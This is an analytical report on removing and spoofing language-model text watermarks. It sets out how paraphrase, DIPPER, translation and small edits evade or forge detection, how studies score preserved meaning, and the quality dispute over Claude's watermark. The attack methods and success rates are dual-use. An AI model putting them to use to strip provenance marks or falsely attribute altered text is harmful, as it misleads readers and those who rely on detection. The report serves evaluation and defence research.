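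The share of rewrites that evade the detector and the share that keep the meaning only set limits on the share that do both. If 70 of 100 rewrites evade the detector and 70 keep the meaning, anywhere from 40 to 70 could do both.

### How the studies scored meaning

DIPPER became a standard attack in these tests. Krishna, Song and colleagues released it in 2023 with their paper *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. It is a version of Google's T5-XXL language model trained on matched paragraphs, and users can choose how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text. Krishna and colleagues counted the meaning as preserved if the P-SP similarity was at least 0.76, the average for a collection of human paraphrases, so many of those human paraphrases would have fallen below the threshold.

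Two other evaluations are less demanding. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on three watermarks and reported average BERTScores without requiring a minimum. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) tested its own watermark and 12 others against four paraphrasers, but measured text quality only before the rewriting.

| Study | Measure of meaning | Minimum score |
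|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues (DIPPER) | P-SP | 0.76 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sentence-BERT similarity; model judge from 1 to 10 | None |
| Huang and colleagues | P-SP | 0.70 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Model judge from 1 to 5; mutual entailment; Sentence-BERT similarity | None |
| Ng and colleagues | BERTScore | None |
| Diaa and colleagues | Model judge with four ratings | 90% |
| Gumma and colleagues | None for the rewrites | None |

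Krishna and colleagues also had people rate a small sample of their paraphrases. Cheng, Hwang, Ng and their colleagues relied on automatic scores. Gumma and colleagues did not score their rewrites, which makes a low detection rate hard to interpret. When a large language model rewrote whole documents, a detector set to flag 1 percent of unwatermarked texts found the original green-list watermark in only 4 to 11 percent of the rewrites. That is a serious weakness if the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, but it may not matter much if they drifted far from it.

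Hwang and colleagues give the most detailed instructions to their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A score of 5 requires that each text follow from the other. A 4 allows minor nuances or omissions, and a 3 means the main idea survived but some important details or relations did not. The judge must ignore style, tone, length and order, and treat a mismatch in numbers, names, dates or negation as a serious error. The scale therefore comes closest to "same stated facts". The judge should also not penalise added details that leave the meaning unchanged, but this fits badly with the requirement for a 5, because a rewrite with an added detail no longer follows from the original.

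Cheng and colleagues ask their judge only to rate how far a rewrite keeps the original's meaning, from 1 (totally different) to 10 (the same). On this scale, DIPPER scored 5.28 when it only changed words and 6.34 when it also reordered the text. On Hwang and colleagues' scale, reordering lowered DIPPER's score, from 3.45 to 3.04 in one test and from 3.70 to 3.25 in another. The difference in the judges' instructions may not fully explain these opposite results, because the texts and watermarks differed too.

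The ranking of the methods depends on the measure, even when the texts are the same. The next table shows Hwang and colleagues' results for SimMark, a watermark that works on sentences instead of single tokens.

| Rewriting method | Evaded the detector | Judge (1–5) | Mutual entailment | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase by Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 4.75 | 0.96 | 0.904 |
| DIPPER | 5.4% | 3.45 | 0.93 | 0.908 |
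| DIPPER with reordering | 8.2% | 3.04 | 0.86 | 0.878 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 87.2% | 3.45 | 0.73 | 0.830 |
| Hwang and colleagues' method | 82.6% | 4.11 | 0.86 | 0.857 |

DIPPER scores slightly higher than a plain paraphrase on Sentence-BERT similarity, but the judge rates it more than a full point lower for keeping the meaning. A tester who required an average similarity of 0.87 would accept DIPPER with reordering and reject Hwang and colleagues' method, while requiring an average of 4 from the judge would reverse both decisions. The judge's instructions mention dates and negation, which embeddings often miss, so its score is probably the better guide to whether stated facts were kept. Measuring how much better would require human ratings of the same texts.

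Some of Cheng and colleagues' similarity scores are puzzling. Texts with 30 percent of their words deleted scored between 0.01 and 0.04, about as low as unrelated texts would, so something may have gone wrong in producing or scoring them. Unattacked text scored about 0.55, which cannot be its similarity to itself. It may be the similarity between two different texts written from the same prompt, which would make it a useful baseline. Rescaling with b = 0.55 lowers the score for GPT-4o's paraphrases from 0.88 to 0.73 and the score for a mid-sized version of Cheng and colleagues' own method from 0.78 to 0.51, which roughly doubles the gap between the two methods.

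Reading the rewrites helps more than any of these scores. Hwang and colleagues print one example of a successful removal, in which the z-score falls from 6.03 to 0.83. The text is about a Singaporean businessman, and the rewrite keeps his name, his wealth, his wife's 13 supermarkets and their 5,000 employees. But it also makes some small changes:

- In the original, graciousness "might not seem like the most important thing" in a nation's success. In the rewrite, it "may appear insignificant".
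- In the original, the man runs his fortune "by the age of 45", so he may be older now. In the rewrite, he is "just 45 years old".
- The wife's "chain" of supermarkets has become a "franchise", which is a different kind of business.

A judge could reasonably give this rewrite a 4. It would be good enough for most readers, but a newspaper that printed it instead of the original might have to run a correction.

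The original texts can also be a problem. Both studies took most of their watermarked texts from OPT-1.3B, a small 2022 model whose prose is often muddled. In another of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a speaker talks about wanting to stay with an in-law "a little too much priority". A paraphraser has to guess what this means before it can preserve the meaning. When the researchers made a watermark stronger, which distorted the text more, the judge's scores for the rewrites fell. The researchers attribute this to the poorer originals.

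### How ε changes the headline

Hwang and colleagues' method has a setting that controls how strongly the paraphraser avoids the original's wording. They tested different strengths on SIR, the watermark that had resisted plain paraphrase best, using Llama 3.1 8B as the paraphraser. In the table below, strength 0 is a plain paraphrase. The last column shows what the published averages imply about the share of texts that both evaded the detector and scored at least 4.

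| Strength | Evaded the detector | Average judge score | Possible joint success at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2% | 4.76 | 42–54% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 4.69 | 59–74% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 4.62 | 69–88% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 4.48 | 71–97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 4.24 | 62–100% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 3.79 | 39–93% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 2.94 | 0–65% |

From strength 0 to 4, the success rate rises from 54.2 to 99.6 percent while the judge's score drops by half a point. Above strength 4, the attacker gains almost nothing and the rewrites keep losing meaning. At strength 9, the average score is below 3, so the typical rewrite has lost or changed important details.

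With the same watermark, paraphraser and judge, the attack's reported success rate depends on the minimum average score a tester requires. At a minimum of 4.7, only the plain paraphrase qualifies, and the attack works about half the time. The rate rises to 88 percent at a minimum of 4.6, 97 percent at 4.4 and 99.6 percent at 4.

The last column comes from applying ε to each text, as the definition requires. The judge gives whole numbers. For an average of 4.24, the share of rewrites scoring below 4 is largest if those all score 3 and the rest score 5. If p is that share,

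3p + 5(1 − p) = 4.24, so p = 0.38

At least 62 percent of the rewrites therefore scored 4 or 5, and possibly all of them did. Since 99.6 percent evaded the detector, between about 62 and 100 percent both evaded it and scored 4 or 5. The ranges for strengths 2, 3 and 4 overlap so much that the averages don't reveal which setting is best for an attacker who needs every text to score at least 4. The researchers have the individual scores, so they could easily publish the joint figure.

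They used strength 4 in their main experiments with this model. They chose it by raising the setting until at least one of 50 trial paraphrases began to repeat itself endlessly, so a fault in fluency determined how much meaning the paraphrases lost.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied a setting of their method on 50 texts that carried a different watermark. The gentlest version evaded detection in 32 percent of cases, with a Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.86. The most aggressive version evaded it in 96 percent, with a similarity of 0.68. If ε were 0.80, the highest evasion rate would be 72 percent.

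Better paraphrasers make it easier to remove a watermark and keep the meaning. When Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama, the average score was 4.72, close to that of Llama's plain paraphrases, and a detector that flags 1 percent of human texts caught only about 2 percent of the rewrites. Part of the high score may be bias, because the judge, GPT-4o, belongs to the same model family as the paraphraser. But Cheng and colleagues saw the same tendency within the Llama family, where that bias doesn't apply because their judge was a GPT model. Their method scored 6.10 out of 10 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 8.02 with a 70-billion-parameter one. All these paraphrasers are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the table probably overstates the trade-off an attacker faces today.

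For some watermarks, there is hardly any trade-off between evading detection and keeping the meaning. Llama's plain paraphrases already evaded the detector for the original green-list watermark in 88.8 percent of cases, and the detector for a watermark called DIP in 99.8 percent.

### Evasion without meaning

Longer texts give a detector more evidence, so Hwang and colleagues repeated their comparison on 500 texts of 600 tokens each, written by a stronger model. They set the detector to flag 1 percent of human texts. It still caught 57.7 percent of plain paraphrases, 41.2 percent of DIPPER's rewrites and 25.2 percent of the rewrites in which DIPPER also reordered the text. It caught 20.8 percent of texts rewritten with Cheng and colleagues' method and 4.0 percent of those rewritten with Hwang and colleagues' own method.

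Cheng and colleagues' method ranks second of the five on evasion alone, with nearly 80 percent of its rewrites evading the detector. But its average score for meaning was 1.33 out of 5, where 1 stands for a fundamentally different or unrelated meaning. With whole-number scores, at least 67 percent of the rewrites must have scored 1, and at most 11 percent can have scored 4 or 5. Joint success at ε = 4, which requires a rewrite to evade the detector and score at least 4 for meaning, was therefore at most 11 percent.

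The rewrites were fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 7.19, almost the same as the 7.13 for plain paraphrases. A reader without the original would have had little reason to suspect anything. Hwang and colleagues explain that the method blanks out parts of the text and has a model fill them in, and that the gaps do more damage in longer texts. The method had done much better on shorter texts, with 3.45 in the SimMark test. Hwang and colleagues were testing a rival's method, and its developers might have tuned it differently.

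Ng and colleagues report a similar case. One of their three watermarks hides a digital signature in the text, and every attack, including translation into German and back, removed it every time. The translated texts still had a BERTScore of 0.80, although their average readability was −288 on a scale where ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. Readability that low requires extremely long sentences or words, so the translation software probably produced something close to gibberish.

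On another of the researchers' watermarks, randomly swapping words and paraphrasing with a model called BART both had a BERTScore of 0.92, so both attacks would have passed a minimum of 0.90. But the swapped texts averaged more than nine grammatical errors each, compared with about one in the paraphrases. The paraphrases may also have been incomplete, because the version of BART that the researchers used was trained to summarise news articles.

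### The detector has a threshold too

Success rates also depend on the threshold a study uses to count a watermark as removed. For a watermark with one fixed green list, Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the z-score fell below 0, and the best paraphraser, Pegasus, succeeded in 23 percent of cases. The highest z-score among its rewrites was 3.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed them all, and the success rate would have been 100 percent.

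The stricter rule is hard to defend, because even texts without a watermark often fail it. Their z-scores averaged −0.52 with a standard deviation of 1.39. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about a third lie above 0 and would count as still watermarked. The problem is worse for SynthID-Text, because the cut-off was a score of 0.5 and the median for unwatermarked text was 0.500. Perfect removal would therefore have counted as success only about half the time, so Pegasus's reported 14 percent should be compared with about 50 percent rather than 100.

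A study therefore has two thresholds, one for the detector and one for meaning, and changing either can change its main result. Cheng, Hwang, Gumma and their colleagues all follow the common practice of setting the detector to flag a fixed share of human-written texts, often 1 percent, which makes detection rates comparable across studies. There is no equivalent convention for the meaning threshold, ε.

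### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, approaches removal through a mathematical proof. It concerns "strong" watermarks, which an attacker with limited computing power could not remove without making the text worse. The authors prove that no such watermark can exist if certain premises hold. Informally, there are four:

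1. The attacker can check whether a text is a good response to the prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes to a text, and each has a reasonable chance of leaving it a good response.
3. By repeating such changes and keeping only those that pass the check, the attacker can get from any good response to practically any other in a feasible number of steps. After enough steps, the current text no longer depends on where the process began.
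4. The detector rarely flags text that was written without the watermark, so it flags only a small share of all good responses.

After many steps, the attacker has what is effectively a random good response, which the detector will flag about as rarely as any other unwatermarked text. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. In the paper's experiments, the process removed all three watermarks tested with little loss of quality.

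The check in the first premise compares the text with the prompt, not with the original. The proof therefore covers the text's quality as an answer, not whether it keeps the original's meaning in any stricter sense. A notice that the clinic will not reopen before 4 May may well become one announcing 12 June, which is an equally good response if the prompt left the date open. The proof thus allows changes that the constrained definition was meant to rule out. Cheng and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the method doesn't guarantee any preservation of meaning.

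One could try to repair the argument by replacing "good response to the prompt" with "text whose similarity to the original is at least ε". The third premise then becomes harder to satisfy, because the attacker has to move within a much smaller set of texts. The fourth may fail, because a low false-alarm rate applies only to text unrelated to the watermark, and paraphrases of a watermarked text are related to it. If a watermark depended only on what a text states, every faithful paraphrase would carry it, and the attacker could never remove it by moving among them. The proof doesn't rule out such a watermark or show that one can be built.

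The argument is stronger when the prompt specifies the content. If a user asks for a notice and supplies the date, the reason for the closure and the pharmacy's role, every good response contains the same facts, so a rewrite that passes the quality check comes close to preserving the meaning.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues disputed the premises in a 2025 paper, *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They ran the process and found that texts kept traces of their origin even after hundreds of changes, which contradicts the third premise. Automatic judges of quality were right only 77 percent of the time, which weakens the first premise. The process removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, but that figure fell to 10 percent after people checked the quality of the results.

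This is good evidence that small random changes were a poor attack with the models of that time. But the proof was published with the expectation that its premises would become easier to satisfy as models improve, and a test of particular models can't refute that. The reply should also give limited comfort to anyone relying on a watermark, because an attacker doesn't have to make small random changes. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, a single plain paraphrase succeeded more than 26 percent of the time against nearly every watermark.

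### Translation

Translation can change nearly all of a text's wording and still keep all its content. When a green-list detector reads a French translation of a watermarked English text, it checks French tokens, which the watermark never influenced. About as many of them are green as chance predicts, so the watermark is gone. In their 2024 paper *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, Zhiwei He and colleagues found that detection was no better than guessing after a model's answers were translated into another language. They checked that the translated answers were still good, but this again measures the quality of the answers more than whether their meaning stayed the same.

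Translating a text into another language and back is a weaker attack. Ng and colleagues tried this with French, German and Spanish, and it removed the SynthID-Text and fixed green list watermarks in only 2 to 5 percent of cases. Their strict cut-offs explain only part of this low rate, because the average z-score for the fixed green list was still between 6.0 and 6.5 after translation, well above the usual threshold of 4.

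Working with a small language model and sentence-by-sentence translation software, Corradetti sent 90 watermarked passages through six different chains of languages, all ending in English. After a single trip through Spanish, about 77 percent of the original tokens were back in place. A longer route through French, German and Spanish, with a return to English after each, still left 59 percent in place. The watermark survives because a literal translator tends to restore the original words.

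The detector still flagged 464 of the 540 translated passages, but the rate depended on the type of watermark. It flagged 173 of 180 passages when the whole text used one green list. It flagged only 126 of 180 when the preceding token determined the green list, because changing one word also changes the green list for the next.

Some of the lowest scores came from damaged text. In 11 of the 540 cases, the z-score became strongly negative or impossible to compute. In 10 of these, the translation software had started to repeat itself, which made the text longer, once from 180 tokens to 881. An attack success rate without a constraint on meaning would count all 11 as removals.

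A translation service could add its own watermark, but the source text fixes most of the content and leaves little room for one. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tested the green-list method on translations of single German sentences. The method detected only about 40 percent of the marked sentences, and more than 40 percent of the sentences it flagged had no watermark. The paper's own method, which chooses between whole translations, detected about 80 percent of the marked sentences.

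### Equal similarity, unequal watermarks

On average, the closer a rewrite stays to the original, the more of the watermark survives. Across Corradetti's six chains, the typical embedding similarity between the first and last version fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and the share of the z-score that survived fell from 68 to 50 percent.

For an individual text, the assumption can be badly wrong. Corradetti picked out 95 chains whose final texts had similarities to the original between 0.93 and 0.95, yet the share of the z-score that survived ranged from 28.5 to 99.8 percent. A typical green-list text in this experiment started with a z-score of 9.6. Keeping 99.8 percent of that leaves it at about 9.6, but keeping 28.5 percent leaves 2.7, which is too low for a detector with a threshold of 4 to flag the text.

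The reason lies in how a detector counts. When the preceding token determines the green list, a position contributes to the watermark only if its own token and the one before it have both survived. Corradetti calls such a position intact and shows that, if edits replace tokens without changing the length of the text,

expected z-score after the rewrite / expected z-score before = intact positions / all scored positions

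The result therefore depends on both the number of surviving tokens and their arrangement. Corradetti tested this on artificial sequences of 400 tokens, each with half its tokens replaced.

| Where the replaced tokens were | Share of the z-score predicted to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| In one continuous block | 0.496 | 0.488 |
| Scattered at random | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| At every second position | 0 | −0.005 |

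In the first case, half the sequence is untouched, and nearly all of the positions in that half still count. In the last, every surviving token follows a replaced one, so no position counts. An editor who rewrites the second half of a letter may leave more of the watermark in place than one who makes small changes throughout, even if both keep the same number of words. A similarity score for the whole letter doesn't show where the changes are, so it can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of edit.

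Testers therefore can't use similarity to measure how strong an attack is. Suppose one study's watermark survived rewrites with an average similarity of 0.94, and another study's watermark did not survive rewrites with the same average. The second watermark may be weaker, or the rewrites in the second study may have spread their changes more evenly. To compare the watermarks fairly, testers would need to use the same rewriting method for both and run a detector on each result.

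Corradetti also claims that the route between two versions matters in its own right, with a text losing more of its watermark if its vectors stray further on the way to the same endpoint. Corradetti fixed the criterion for a statistical test before taking any measurements, and the results met it for two of the three watermark types. However, the roughly 180 chains for each type came from only 30 passages, and after a correction for this, only one type still met the criterion. The routes that strayed furthest also tended to end furthest from the original, so the effect of the route is hard to separate from that of the endpoint. Corradetti doesn't claim that the detour itself causes the loss.

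All the similarities in this experiment come from one multilingual embedding model, which is built to place a sentence and its translation close together. Two chains that each have a similarity of 0.94 may therefore differ in how many facts they preserved, and nobody read the passages to check. The counting rule is more reliable because it depends only on which tokens remain and where.

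## Whether the watermark respects meaning

A watermark detector counts tokens regardless of their meaning. This leaves open whether adding the watermark changes what a text says and whether the watermark should survive an edit that reverses the text's meaning.

### Preserving the probabilities or preserving a text

Invisible characters and signed notes attached to a file are added to a text that already exists and can leave it exactly as it was. Claude's text watermark acts while the model is choosing its words, so there is no earlier version to preserve. It can still preserve the probability of each text the model might write.

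Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark. They call a way of drawing words non-distortionary if, for every word x,

average over r of P(x is chosen, given r) = p(x)

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for the word, and r is the random seed the software computes from the key and the preceding words.

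SynthID-Text meets this condition by holding a tournament. In one round, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, and the key assigns every word a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and chance decides ties. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, write the resulting probability as

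p′(x) = (1 + g(x) − q) × p(x)

where g(x) is the word's 0 or 1 and q is the total probability of all words with a 1. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60 percent chance and "grey" 40 percent. The key can treat the two words in four ways, all equally likely.

| "overcast" | "grey" | Chance of "overcast" after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% |

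The watermark leaves the distribution unchanged on average, so the average chance is still 60 percent. But in a particular sentence the key may well have lowered the chance to 36 percent, and after many rounds one of the words often has nearly all the probability.

The green-list method doesn't preserve a word's average chance of being chosen. Suppose a word has a 90 percent chance and a single competitor, and each is green half the time, independently of the other. With δ = 2, the likelier word's average chance falls to about 83 percent, whereas the tournament would keep it at 90 percent.

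The guarantee covers a whole response only if the software also skips any context it has already used, since the same few words would otherwise produce the same choice again. If the software tracks contexts only within each response, every response has the right probabilities on its own, but ten people who send the same prompt could get more similar wording than ten independent draws would give. Dathathri and colleagues proved that the guarantee extends to any fixed number of responses if the software tracks contexts across all of them.

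### Gruber's objection

In its account of 14 August 2026, Anthropic claims that the watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of what Claude writes. It compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, which changes the moves but leaves no player better or worse off. On its support page, Anthropic makes a stronger-sounding claim, that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response.

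The technology writer John Gruber rejected both claims in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are different sentences, and a writing tool should always pick the best word. A keyed method must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the best one less likely. Gruber concludes that this must make the text worse, unless the model's own scores are wrong.

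Gruber's premise is right, as the fall from 60 to 36 percent shows, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the key raises the chance of the same word to 84 percent just as often. If p(x) is the average probability of word x and u(x) is how good x would be in the sentence, the expected quality is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all words, so it stays the same if the average probabilities do. The argument works better against green lists, which the article says the technique uses.

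The point about synonyms is also true, but it applies equally to text without a watermark, where a random number would have chosen between "leaped" and "jumped". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replies to Gruber that users can't tell truly random choices from pseudorandom ones. Daniel Jalkut, in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, adds that a choice made with the watermark's key is as likely to improve a passage as to spoil it, because there is no "one true token" for the model to pick.

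Gruber also sees an admission in Anthropic's statement that code carries less of the watermark than prose, as if precision mattered only in code. A more ordinary explanation is that a watermark has almost no effect where the model has no real choice, as with "Obama" after "Barack", and code has more such places than prose.

Part of the objection doesn't depend on quality. Gruber holds that only the user's needs should influence the words a tool writes for that user. Someone who takes this view could accept every figure Anthropic might publish and still object to the watermark.

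### Evidence about quality

In the largest published test, Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Google's Gemini. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percent and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermark, but neither was statistically significant. Gruber replies that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. This criticism is fair, because such ratings can rule out serious damage but are a poor test of slightly worse wording.

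Human raters also compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers and saw no difference in quality. This is better evidence on Gruber's point because the raters saw both versions side by side. Anthropic reports that its own tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

In an independent test, *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how ten watermarks affected a small model's performance on four tasks. On three of them, SynthID-Text changed the score by between −1.3 and +0.1 points. On the fourth, which required short factual answers, the score fell from 33.0 to 25.5, but with only 200 questions, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. An older method of Aaronson's, which also changes only the source of randomness, raised the same score to 37.5.

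In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (Daring Fireball, 2026), Gruber says watermarking might not affect quality, but he thinks this is highly unlikely and expects that Anthropic would show examples if it were true. Examples can't settle the question, because two unwatermarked answers to the same prompt also differ, and one will usually be better. A pair in which the watermarked answer is worse therefore doesn't show that the watermark made it worse.

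A blind test could show whether the watermark makes answers worse. Skilled editors would compare many pairs of answers to the same prompts without knowing which answers were watermarked. Some pairs would contain one watermarked answer and others none. If the watermark is harmless, editors should prefer the watermarked answer about half the time. About 9,600 comparisons would measure that rate to within one percentage point. A second test could count factual errors with the watermark on and off, and a third could ask for ten answers to each prompt and measure how much they vary.

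For now, the mathematics is the best reason to believe Anthropic's claim about average quality. It applies to Claude only if Anthropic's version follows the published design, and Anthropic hasn't explained how its version handles repeated contexts. The support page's claim about meaning is harder to defend if it refers to a particular response, because that response has no unwatermarked original whose meaning it could keep.

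### Spoofing by a small edit

Spoofing is the reverse of removal. The attacker makes a text carry a model's watermark even though the model did not write that content. The easiest way is to change a word or two in a watermarked text.

Suppose a watermarked letter of 200 tokens says "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May." If 110 of the letter's tokens are green, compared with the 50 expected by chance, its z-score is 9.8. Deleting "not" removes one token and changes the green list for the next. Even if the letter loses two green tokens as a result, 108 of the remaining 199 are green and the z-score is still 9.5. The detector would still attribute the letter to the model, even though it now wrongly tells patients that the clinic will reopen before 4 May.

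Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack as "piggyback spoofing" in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. They found that 94 percent of texts were still detected as watermarked at the usual threshold after a model changed a few words to make them false. A watermark that survives more editing lets an attacker change more of the text. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also raises the question of where edited text ends and spoofed text begins.

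One response is to treat the mark as showing only that Claude was involved in writing the text. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is not conclusive, because someone may have changed the text after Claude processed it. The mark on the altered letter is then correct, since Claude wrote nearly all of it. That is enough for a reader who wants to know whether AI was involved, but checking whether Claude gave this advice requires a mark that disappears when "not" is deleted.

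### Watermarks trained on meaning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tried to build a watermark that fails when the meaning changes. A language model paraphrases an existing text, adding the watermark as it writes. A small neural network, the mapping model, determines the green list from the meaning of the whole text instead of from the preceding token. The detector runs the same network on the text it receives. If an edit has changed the meaning enough, the network produces a different list, and the old tokens match it only by chance.

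The list has to depend on the whole text because a late edit leaves everything before it intact. In the paper's example, an attacker changes the last word of "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good" to "bad". If the watermark is based on preceding words, this edit removes it from only that one token.

To train the network, the researchers made altered versions of each original x. For the preserving version x⁺, a language model paraphrased the text with instructions to keep its intent, length and tone. They made the distorting versions x⁻ in three ways:

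- A language model reversed the sentiment of the text with as few changes as possible, and the researchers kept the result only if a check confirmed the reversal.
- It did the same but changed only the second half.
- The researchers inserted hateful phrases at random places and kept the texts that a safety classifier flagged.

Training then reduced the loss

max(0, sim(f(x), f(x⁻)) − sim(f(x), f(x⁺)) + α)

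where f is the network's output, from which the green list follows, and sim is cosine similarity. This is the kind of loss used to train P-SP, with a distorted text in place of the unrelated sentence and an adjustable margin α.

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, started from this network and trained it directly on detection results. At each step, the software watermarked a text, and another model paraphrased it, reversed its sentiment or wrote two to five hateful sentences to insert into it. Training rewarded the network for high detection scores on the watermarked text and its paraphrase, and for low scores on the two distorted versions.

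The network could take a shortcut by learning to recognise hate speech and giving it a low score, whether or not the text had ever carried a watermark. An and colleagues therefore made the same alterations to unwatermarked texts and penalised the network when the scores of those texts moved away from a neutral 0.5. Without this penalty, the detector learned to recognise the alterations themselves. The penalty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

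The table gives results for news articles paraphrased by Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is an AUROC in percent, the chance that a text of the given kind scores higher than an unwatermarked one.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list from the preceding token | 100.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 98.0 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
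| An and colleagues | 97.3 | 95.1 | 31.8 | 1.3 |

The ordinary green-list watermark nearly always survives a reversal of sentiment but often fails after a faithful paraphrase, which is the opposite of what a watermark that respects meaning should do. Liu and colleagues' watermark fails when the meaning is distorted, as it should, but survives paraphrase no better than the green list. An and colleagues' watermark fails under distortion and survives paraphrase better. It also survived paraphrasing by a model not used in training (99.2) and translation into Chinese and back (94.4).

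A text that has simply lost its watermark should score about the same as unwatermarked text, which would give a figure of 50 in the last two columns. Both studies instead treat lower figures as better, down to zero. A figure of 1.3 means that texts with inserted hate speech score below almost all unwatermarked texts, so the hate speech itself still affects the detector's score. This stops the detector from attributing these texts to the model, but it doesn't mean that it has identified a change in meaning.

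Adding these watermarks can also change a text's meaning, and this change can be measured against the original. GPT-4o rated how well the watermarked paraphrases matched their originals on a scale from 1 to 3. Paraphrases with An and colleagues' watermark averaged 2.65, the highest of the six watermarks tested. With whole-number ratings, at least 17 percent of those paraphrases must have scored below 3.

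A watermark designed to disappear when the meaning changes also gives people a new way to remove it. Someone who wants an unmarked favourable review can ask an AI for a hostile one and then have its sentiment reversed. The detector would probably miss the result, even though most of the text would still be AI-written.

### Keeping the mark and adding a warning

DualGuard avoids that loophole by using two watermarks. Li and colleagues trained a network to produce a standard and an "adversarial" watermark that agree on harmless text but differ on malicious text. While the model writes, the software compares the two every 12 tokens and uses the adversarial one if they differ by a lot. The detector can then flag a text as watermarked and separately warn that someone may have tampered with it. A malicious passage should carry the adversarial watermark if the model wrote it and mostly lack it if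 an attacker added the passage later.

To make the watermark tolerate paraphrase, Li and colleagues trained the network to give similar watermarks to texts with similar embeddings. To make it sensitive to distortion, they used a sentiment classifier to sort a collection of sentences into benign and malicious, so "malicious" in practice meant negative. Neither part of the training used originals paired with altered versions. The sentiment classifier gave ordinary, unaltered watermarked texts prompted by book passages an average score of 50.75 out of 100, just above the cut-off of 50.

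In the tests, GPT-4.1 wrote both the paraphrases and the malicious versions. On news texts from Llama 3.1 8B, the watermark had an AUROC of 92 percent both for telling paraphrased watermarked text from human text and for telling malicious versions from faithful paraphrases. The other watermarks scored close to chance on the second task. Word overlap would have done little to separate the two kinds of rewrite, because their ROUGE-L scores against the originals were almost the same.

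The detector has a high AUROC but is weak at strict thresholds. When it is allowed to wrongly flag only 5 percent of faithful paraphrases, it catches 26 percent of the malicious versions. The test was also easier than it should have been, because Li and colleagues kept only malicious versions that their training classifier recognised as malicious.

Feng and colleagues take a simpler approach, looking for edits of any kind rather than changes in meaning. They combine a robust signal, which depends on the preceding token, with a fragile one, which depends on all the text so far. Any visible edit disturbs the fragile signal from that point on. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on intact texts, their detector flags 96 to 100 percent of texts with reversed sentiment, compared with 4 to 13 percent for SynthID-Text alone. However, it would flag a corrected spelling mistake near the beginning as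 readily as a missing "not", and it could miss a "not" deleted from the last sentence because too little text follows. The method therefore suits a publisher who wants to certify exact wording but not one who allows copy-editing.

### What this asks of a measure

A watermark that respects meaning needs a measure that gives a high score to a complete rewording and a low score to a one-word reversal. For the clinic notice, "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May" must score higher than the notice with "not" removed. Ordinary embeddings often rank such pairs in the wrong order, so these researchers trained their own networks.

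The distorting examples used to train these watermarks consist of reversed sentiment, hate speech and negative text. None of the three studies of trained watermarks tested a changed date, a wrong name or a "not" missing from a neutral sentence. Training on negative text may not help with such errors. For example, dropping the "not" from a letter that says the clinic will not reopen before 4 May makes the letter, if anything, more positive. Training on more kinds of error might help, though an embedding model trained to detect negation became less sensitive to replaced names. A useful test would fix one detection threshold and report how many altered texts lose the watermark for each kind of error, along with the share of faithful paraphrases that keep it.

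The detector also has less information than someone comparing two texts, because it never receives the original. It has to derive nearly the same green list from every faithful paraphrase and a different one from every distortion. It can't do this perfectly, because small changes can add up to a distortion. A lenient reader might accept each small step from "will not reopen before 4 May" to "will reopen in early May". If the list stayed the same at every step, the distorted last version would have the same list as the first. The list therefore has to change at some step, between two versions that this reader would call paraphrases.

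## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to strip hidden signals

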